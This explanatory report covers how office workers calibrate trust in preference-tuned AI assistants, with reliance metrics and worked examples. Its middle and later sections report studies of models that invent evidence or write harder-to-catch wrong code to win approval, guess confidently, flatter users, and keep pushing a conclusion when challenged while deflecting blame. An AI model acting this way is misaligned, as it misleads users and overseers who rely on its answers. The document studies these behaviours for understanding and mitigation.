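# How workers calibrate trust in preference-tuned AI assistants

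## What does it mean to trust an assistant the right amount?

Trust calibration is the process by which people come to trust a machine about as much as its performance warrants. Much of the older research on it concerns pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. Office workers now face the same problem, because many companies give their staff an AI assistant, a program built on a large language model, which learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. A customer service agent might see a suggested reply to a complaint, a new employee might ask how to claim back a train fare, and an analyst might ask for a summary of forty contracts. Some of the answers will be wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read as smoothly as the right ones, so workers have to decide whether to use each one.

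### How an assistant is preference-tuned

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model that has had only this training. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush, then continues off topic with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

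Developers therefore train the model further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. First, developers teach the model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's comparisons between answers and use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts the answers people would prefer. Third, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, calls Direct Preference Optimization the most notable method of this kind. Preference tuning is the general term for all of these methods.

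The score approximates what people like to read. It rewards truth only to the extent that the people comparing the answers could recognise it, so training can make an error more convincing.

Preference tuning is now only one part of training an assistant, though. Lambert describes it as largely concerned with style, and places it alongside instruction training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where the developer can verify the answer. Developers still use it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers. But because current assistants go through several kinds of training, a worker's reaction to an assistant cannot by itself show which kind is responsible.

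### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later researchers still start from, defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour. In their model, your beliefs about a machine shape your attitude towards it, your attitude shapes what you intend to do, and you act on that intention unless something prevents you.

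Workers do not always rely on an assistant as much or as little as they trust it. A support agent with six chats open may send a suggested reply she doubts because she has no time to write another. An analyst who trusts the assistant may still recompute a figure that a regulator will read. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank client who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

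In the experiment behind *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how readily they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that questionnaires warrant caution because people may express high trust in a system that happens to agree with them. A manager who learns from a staff survey that people trust the assistant therefore still knows fairly little about whether they accept its mistakes.

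### Too much and too little

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust, and give examples of the harm from both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

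Over-reliance is the act of accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is the act of rejecting or ignoring a right one. Automation bias, which can lead to over-reliance, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Writers often confuse the tendency with the act. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, which combines the cause with its effect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of such cases, makes a more useful distinction. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, as when a support agent sends a draft without opening the refund policy in the next browser tab. In strong automation bias, the person knows of the evidence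 and follows the machine anyway, as when the agent has just read the policy and still sends a draft that contradicts it.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, describe algorithm aversion, in which people rely on a system too little, ignoring its accurate recommendations or avoiding it altogether. The causes they list include an inflated view of one's own ability, past errors by the machine and discomfort with automation.

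A worker can also accept a wrong answer without being biased, because nothing on the screen showed that it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a machine's errors follow no pattern a person can detect, the best policy is to accept every answer if the machine is more accurate than the person, and none if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when wrong answers differ noticeably from right ones.

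### Four outcomes and a hundred tickets

An answer can be right or wrong, and the worker can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, an assistant drafts replies to 100 tickets (customer requests) and gets 85 right. A reviewer then goes through the drafts.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is right (85) | 80 (correct reliance) | 5 (under-reliance) |
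| Draft is wrong (15) | 12 (over-reliance) | 3 (error caught) |

She fixes the three errors she catches, and she replaces the five right drafts she rejects with wrong replies of her own.

Researchers usually compute two rates from a table like this. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepted (12 of 15, or 80%). The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that she rejected (5 of 85, or about 6%). Customers end up with 80 + 3 = 83 correct replies, compared with the 85 they would have had without the reviewer.

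Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the arithmetic behind results of this kind. To get the final accuracy, add the number of right answers the person keeps to the number of wrong answers the person overrides, and divide by the number of all answers: here (80 + 3) / 100, or 83%. A reviewer therefore helps only when her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones. In the example the count is three against five. The 6% looks harmless beside the 80%, but it applies to a much larger pile. Write $a$ for the assistant's accuracy, $c$ for the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and $u$ for the share of its right answers that she spoils. Review then pays when

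$$(1-a)\,c > a\,u.$$

When the assistant is 85% accurate and she spoils five right answers in every hundred replies, she has to correct more than a third of its errors to do better than no review at all. She corrects a fifth. If the assistant improved to 95% and she kept spoiling right answers at the same rate, she would spoil between five and six replies in every hundred. The assistant would make only five errors in those hundred, so even if she corrected all five, customers would be worse off than with no review.

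The example is harsh in one respect. Schoeffer and colleagues model decisions with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, where rejecting the right answer always produces the wrong one. Written replies are not like that. A reviewer who rejects a good draft may well write another good one and lose nothing but time. Had all five of her replacements been right, the total would have been 88. (The reverse holds too: a reviewer can spot an error and then write a fresh one.)

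### What the person would have done alone

The over-reliance rate leaves something out. When the reviewer accepts a wrong draft, did the assistant lead her astray, or would she have made a mistake without it? Schemmer and colleagues get at this by having people decide before they see the advice and then again afterwards. They set aside the cases in which the AI's advice merely confirmed the person's own decision, and they compute two rates from the rest:

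- Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person held on to the right answer.

Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

Suppose the reviewer had written her own replies before opening the drafts and had got 70 right: 65 of the 85 tickets that the assistant got right, and 5 of the 15 that it got wrong. On twenty tickets, she began wrong and then saw a right draft. She switched on 15 of them and kept her own wrong answer on 5, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. On five tickets, she began right and then saw a wrong draft. She kept her own answer on three, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. Of the twelve wrong drafts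 she accepted, only two replaced a right answer of her own. She would have got the other ten wrong anyway, so to fix them she needed to know the refund rules better, not to be more suspicious of the assistant.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The advice came from a support vector machine, an older kind of text classifier that involves no preference tuning, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. The results therefore illustrate the method but are weak evidence about office assistants. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to right advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words behind the verdict switched to right advice 39% of the time, a borderline significant difference, and resisted wrong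 advice about as often (69%). Under-reliance was the bigger problem in both groups. Neither accuracy after advice (54% and 56%) nor trust scores (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale) would have revealed that.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis count ten studies that use the simple rates, ten that use the before-and-after ones and two that follow a third scheme. Papers also define over-reliance differently. Schoeffer and colleagues say a person over-relies when she accepts a larger share of answers than the assistant gets right, as the reviewer above does when she accepts 92 drafts from an assistant that is right on 85. Schemmer and colleagues use the term only for a single case in which a person abandons a right answer for wrong advice. Anyone comparing figures from two papers needs to check the denominators.

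In offices, agents seldom write a full reply before reading the suggested one, so workplace records are usually enough to calculate only the simple rates. Even those require someone at the firm to establish which answers were right. More fundamentally, Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's answer can be partly right, or a matter of opinion. They found few experiments on reliance on language models, and most of those ask people whether a factual statement is true. A worker who keeps two paragraphs of a draft, rewrites the third and deletes a doubtful date has neither accepted nor rejected the draft.

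### Why average accuracy is not enough

A worker whose overall level of trust matches the assistant's accuracy can still do poor work if she trusts the wrong drafts. Suppose the reviewer hears the 85% figure and accepts exactly 85 of the 100 drafts. If the fifteen she rejects are all correct, she keeps all fifteen errors. If she also spoils the drafts she rejects, as before, she ends with only 70 correct replies.

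A milder version of this appears in experiments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they did not measurably change how often participants correctly overrode wrong advice (40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them).

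Besides calibration, Lee and See ask for resolution and specificity in trust. Resolution means that large differences in what a machine can do should produce correspondingly large differences in trust. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts some functions of the machine more than others, and temporal specificity is high when their trust follows changes in the machine's ability from one moment or situation to the next.

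If 60 of the hundred tickets concern delivery dates and the assistant gets 58 of those right, while 40 concern refunds and it gets 27 right, its average is still 85%. But 13 of the 15 errors are in the refund replies, so a reviewer who knows this can skim the delivery replies and spend her time on refunds. Adjusting her trust by task helps her a lot but isn't enough, because about two-thirds of the refund drafts are also right. To tell these from the wrong ones, she needs some sign in the answer itself, such as a sum larger than the order or a rule she can't find in the policy. If the company changes its refund terms, an assistant still using the old ones immediately becomes less accurate, though its answers read the same as before.

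Some users say they already adjust in this way. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT in the winter of 2024–25. About 11% described varying their trust with the situation. One of them trusted the information fully where a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80% where it had to be correct. The habit is sensible, but it confuses trust with reliance. Trust should follow the assistant's accuracy, which does not fall because a question is important. Reliance should change with the stakes, in particular how much the person checks before using the answer. The survey also records only what people say they do, and questionnaire answers differ enough from behaviour that it is unclear whether they do it.

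### Three workplaces

Customer service agents answer people outside the company, often several at once, with a draft already in the reply box. Most single mistakes are minor (a wrong delivery date, a second email), but an agent who promises a refund against policy can cost the firm significant money. The customer often discovers the error, but the agent who sent the reply may never hear of it, because the complaint may reach a colleague a week later.

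Internal support covers employees' questions about their own company, such as IT faults, expenses, leave, and who has to approve what. The pace is slower, but the person asking is often the least able to judge the answer, which is why they asked. An employee will discover within minutes that the instructions for connecting a printer are wrong, but may not find out that the assistant misstated a notice period until they resign.

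In analysis, the assistant summarises documents, writes a database query or drafts a forecast, and someone uses the result to make a decision. There is usually more time to check the result and more at stake. Errors are also less likely to be noticed without a check, because a wrong total in a plausible table gives nobody an obvious reason to complain.

Existing experiments offer only loose guidance on how reliance should differ between these jobs. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a correct answer is clearly worth the effort, as it is for an email to one's boss but less so for judging the mood of a tweet. They also report that people who lack expertise rely on AI more as tasks get harder. Analysis tends to be both high-stakes and hard, so the first finding suggests less over-reliance there, while the second suggests more reliance among people who lack expertise.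 Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to trained staff who use a real assistant every day.

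## How does preference tuning change the signs by which users judge an answer?

Reviewers rarely have time to work out each answer themselves, so they judge it by signs such as whether its argument is coherent, whether it quotes a source, how confident it sounds, and whether it fits what they already believed. These signs are useful as long as a model that gets something wrong also tends to ramble or contradict itself. Preference tuning rewards the signs directly, so a model can learn to produce them in wrong answers too.

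### Three ways to score an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains the mechanism using three rewards, or scores, that the same answer could receive.

- True correctness ($R^*$) is what the developer wants. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which costs too much for training on a large scale.
- Human approval ($R^{\text{human}}$) is the verdict of one person in limited time. Earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite found that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
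- The training reward ($R^{\text{train}}$) is an automatic imitation of human approval, usually a reward model. It is cheap enough to score every answer the assistant produces in training, and it inherits the raters' weaknesses.

Training pushes up only the training reward. Approval tends to rise with it, but correctness need not.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about staff leave and gets half of them right. Hurried raters approve 90% of its right answers, 30% of wrong answers without a quotation, and 70% of wrong answers that quote the staff handbook, whether or not the quotation is genuine. If none of the wrong answers includes a quotation, raters approve 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of all answers. If training then teaches the assistant to add a quotation to every wrong answer, but nothing about leave, approval rises to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%, while the assistant is still right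 half the time. Learning the leave rules would have raised approval to 90%, but a model may have no way to learn them, and a quotation is easy to produce.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal but does no better, or does worse, on the goal itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies this idea to references. The only way to tell whether an answer that looks sourced really is sourced is to look up the source, and preference training usually skips that step because it is expensive.

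### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on two models that were small even then, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) each. One of them, Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers tuned it with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of this kind of answer and argument. The other was a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.

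The second model, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote short programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The evaluators' verdicts correlated with this crude reward (0.59) nearly as strongly as with each other (0.63), and more strongly than with the programs' actual correctness (0.49).

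The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had already dropped applicants who blindly agreed with the model in a trial round. Nobody knew whether an answer came from the tuned or the untuned version.

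| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after tuning | Wrong answers accepted, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

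Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so differences in accuracy cannot explain its figures. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They worked at least as hard on the tuned model's answers. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

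The errors looked different after tuning. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untuned model's inventions were often nonsensical or irrelevant. When asked about open-access journals, the tuned model made up a passage full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. At other times it quoted real sentences that did not support its answer, which is harder to catch because an evaluator who looks for the quotation will find it. The tuned model's arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent than the untuned model's, which sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other.

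Tuning also made wrong programs harder to spot. Wrong programs from the tuned model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untuned model's typically failed the first. In one case, the tuned program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the untuned one passed 58.3%, yet only the tuned one got past the evaluator. The tuned model's wrong programs also contained fewer of the mistakes programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Their code was more tangled, so evaluators had to fall back on testing.

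Wen and colleagues also trained with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than under the flawed reward. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the training had not rewarded persuasiveness, and evaluators often chose "not sure". This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

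The size of the effect is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a blog post of the same title, they still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and consider this clear both in theory and from systems already in use.

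The jump from 41% to 65% comes from small models of 2023, and possibly from faulty training code, so it is a poor guide to how often a worker will accept errors from a current assistant. The tactics still matter because each one defeats a check that busy people use. For newer models, the evidence is better on two narrower signs: how sure an answer sounds and whether it agrees with the user.

### Sounding sure

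A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. This differs from calibrated trust, which is a property of the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a language model has several kinds of confidence. It computes a probability for each word, it can state a figure such as "80% sure", and it can hedge or decline to answer. These may not match, and office workers see only what appears in the text.

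Preference tuning can damage calibration if raters approve assertive answers even when those answers are flawed, because the reward model will learn to give confident answers high scores. For example, a rater who does not know the company's notice period may well prefer an answer that states it flatly to one that adds "but check your contract".

Another cause is how developers score answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense relay an observation by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a model scores best by always guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the same criticism of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the usual reward is one point for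 a right answer and none for anything else. Using an answer key instead of hurried raters stops rewarding persuasion but still rewards confident guessing.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation. A model trained to imitate text is rewarded for matching how often each continuation occurs, which keeps its probabilities calibrated if the text is representative. Reinforcement learning instead shifts probability towards whatever scored better, so over many rounds even a slight advantage can grow into near-certainty. Direct Preference Optimization has a similar effect because it trains the model to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, regardless of the true odds.

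Xie and colleagues measured the result in five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families. They used the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, the models' average errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, or 11 to 26 percentage points, where zero is perfect. Their confidence tended to cluster near zero or one.

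Comparable figures are hard to find for the assistants that most companies buy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented that RLHF had hurt the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores. They call the review an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

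### Rewards that restore calibration

None of this makes overconfidence unavoidable. A developer can pay the model for admitting doubt. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and then reward it with

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard penalty in weather forecasting. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and only 0.01 at 10%.

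It might seem that a model could exploit this by giving absurd answers and declaring no confidence in them. It would gain nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, $q = p$. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability accurately, while a deliberately absurd answer scores zero.

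*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee fails if the Brier penalty counts for more than the point for correctness. If the penalty is doubled, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12. The absurd answer with zero confidence then gets a higher reward, 0. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on rewards with this flaw learned to exploit it on some questions in realistic datasets.

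A scoring rule by Kalai and colleagues doesn't require the model to state its confidence. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold the developer picks. Answering then gives a better expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

The Brier reward worked well on a small model. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model got 63.0% right with a calibration error of 0.37 under the ordinary reward, and 62.1% right with an error of 0.03 when the Brier term was included. On six other sets of questions, ordinary training raised the error from the untrained model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the Brier reward cut it to 0.21. Even so, the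 model's stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 20 points on unfamiliar material, which an assistant in a company will often encounter.

Xie and colleagues repaired calibration in Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, by training it further to imitate its own correct answers to the reasoning and trivia tasks. Average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Training on the solutions supplied with a maths benchmark lowered the model's score on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on its own solutions raised the score to 94.6%. When they trained the same model with reinforcement learning or Direct Preference Optimization instead, its confidence became less reliable. They measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities, such as the probability of "Yes" when it is prompted to say whether its answer is correct. A worker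 would benefit only if the company built a way to display this measure.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help users decide which answers to check. A model that is right 63% of the time and reports 63% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are more likely to be wrong. Its confidence would have to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The Brier-trained model gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After Xie and colleagues' repair, the figure was 88%. Both teams worked with small models and mostly short, checkable answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers have not settled what the correctness or confidence of an answer means for longer free-form text, which is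 most of what an office assistant writes.

### Where sycophancy comes from

A colleague independently reaching the same conclusion as you is some evidence that it is right. An assistant's agreement is weaker evidence if it would have agreed anyway. Assistants can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An analyst who asks one to confirm that a price rise caused a fall in sales may get that confirmation even if the figures don't support it.

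Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it through two stages of training. In the first, the reward model learns a taste for agreement from human comparisons. In the second, training amplifies that taste. In an idealised version of RLHF, the chance that the tuned model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

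where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the chance before tuning, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes. Suppose that, before tuning, 40% of a model's answers to a mistaken question go along with the mistake, and that the reward model gives every such answer one point more than a correction. With $\beta = 1$ the share rises to 64%, and with $\beta = 2$ to 83%. If the model had gone along only 1% of the time, the same push would have taken it to about 3% and 7%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most where the model was unsure to begin with, and there the user most needs an independent opinion.

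To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken user belief to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The researchers then had a model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model either to agree with users' mistakes or to correct them, depending on what the raters rewarded.

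*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may like the kinder answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the answer that agrees with it is correct. Better-informed raters would solve only the second problem. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial that could distinguish between these reasons. It has 800 American adults answer questions, see an AI's answers and rate them. Some learn the right answer before they rate and others only afterwards.

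Developers can also subtract points when an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop tuning from increasing sycophancy, but they have not tested it in training, and the penalty depends on software that can reliably recognise agreement. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's account, which attributed the flattery to giving too much weight to short-term user preferences.

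### Do people trust an agreeable assistant more?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the largest experiments on this, published in *Science* in 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and were tested from March to August 2025. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

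Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how an AI's approval affects users. In two, people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight exchanges, people given the approving version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than those given the disapproving version.

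Participants also had more "performance trust" in the approving version, by 8%, or 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Cheng and colleagues' measure covers whether the system seems dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, which is the part of trust that matters most at work. Participants also rated the approving version's answers as better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The gain in trust is modest, but it came from a single conversation and went to the version that gave worse advice. Participants did not seem to notice the slant. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they rated the approving and disapproving versions as equally objective.

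In one of the written experiments, 801 participants saw replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, though an AI had produced them all. Participants trusted the replies less when they were labelled as AI, but the approving ones swayed their judgement just as much. A company that marks every draft as AI-generated may make its staff more sceptical of the assistant in general without making them better at resisting its agreement.

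Two features of the study limit what it says about offices. All the conflicts were personal, such as quarrels with relatives or housemates, and none was professional. Someone whose formula the assistant corrects has less pride at stake than someone it blames for a family row, and can usually recalculate. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so some of the difference in trust may reflect annoyance at being told off. (The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.)

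Rates of sycophancy also vary with the subject. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked its assistant Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' results, because the two groups counted different things. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that results are hard to compare because researchers use the word for agreeing with a false claim, for praising too much and for withholding criticism.

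That may partly explain why other studies disagree about trust. Shapira and colleagues cite four studies, including Carro (2024), for the view that systems come to seem less trustworthy when they rarely challenge a mistaken premise. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that its researchers doubt the usual judgment of sycophancy is complete and are testing how people respond to different amounts of it.

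An experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang suggests that tone affects a good deal how users judge a chatbot that adopts their opinions. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) reports that participants discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either kept its opinion or moved towards the participant's, and either complimented the participant or stayed neutral. When it gave compliments and changed its opinion, people grew sceptical and took it for flattery. When it changed its opinion in a neutral tone, they noticed the shift much less, and many found the chatbot more authentic. Workplace assistants mostly write in that neutral tone, so a worker who is on guard against flattery could still fail to notice an assistant adopting her view.

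## What happens when a user challenges the assistant's answer?

An employee who doubts what the assistant told her about parental leave can type "Are you sure?", which takes two seconds and requires no knowledge of the leave policy. But the assistant may then give up a correct answer to please her, which is a form of sycophancy, or defend a wrong one, perhaps with more convincing arguments than before. She can't easily tell whether either has happened, because the assistant would also apologise if it had found a real mistake and stand by its answer if it was right.

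### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

The best-known evidence that assistants defend wrong answers comes from *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. In it, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues analysed how consultants at BCG used GPT-4, which OpenAI tuned with RLHF and released in 2023. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the consultants had to study a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment.

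Accounts of the study give different numbers because they count different things. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the full group as 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 who tried to validate the model's output, and *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a summary by the training firm Skills4Good AI, counts 132 attempts to do so. By these figures, about 30% of the consultants challenged the model, with an average of just under two attempts each. The other 172 may have checked its work elsewhere or not at all.

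The challenges took three forms: checking facts, exposing inconsistencies and disagreeing outright. A consultant might ask where a growth figure came from, point out that two totals don't match, or say that another brand is the better investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in the model's replies under three headings from classical rhetoric:

- Ethos, or credibility, covered replies that displayed calculations, played down errors or shifted the blame.
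- Logos, or logic, covered data comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original conclusion.
- Pathos, or emotion, covered replies that echoed the consultant's language, affirmed her points or spoke of "we".

According to Walsh, when a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics in its favour. If she persisted, it apologised, flattered her and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of these appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model supplied large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

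In one exchange, when a user challenged its answer, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and added that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". The researchers classed this as deflecting responsibility, a tactic for keeping its credibility.

### Is defending an answer a fault?

That reply is a deflection if the consultant had supplied the financial data, but correct and useful if she hadn't. Much of the coding has this problem, because most good replies to a challenge also give reasons, show some working and are polite. Skills4Good AI reports that the pattern of escalation held in all 132 attempts, but under a scheme this broad, nearly any reply that didn't simply give in would count as persuasion.

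Showing that the model was at fault requires knowing whether its recommendation was wrong when it held firm. Walsh writes that it pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but doesn't say how often. Downes (2026) doubts that the task has a correct answer, and remarks that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor's judgement. He also calls the study's picture of AI dated because it rests on a model from 2023. The study can't show that preference tuning caused the behaviour, because the consultants had no version of GPT-4 without it for comparison.

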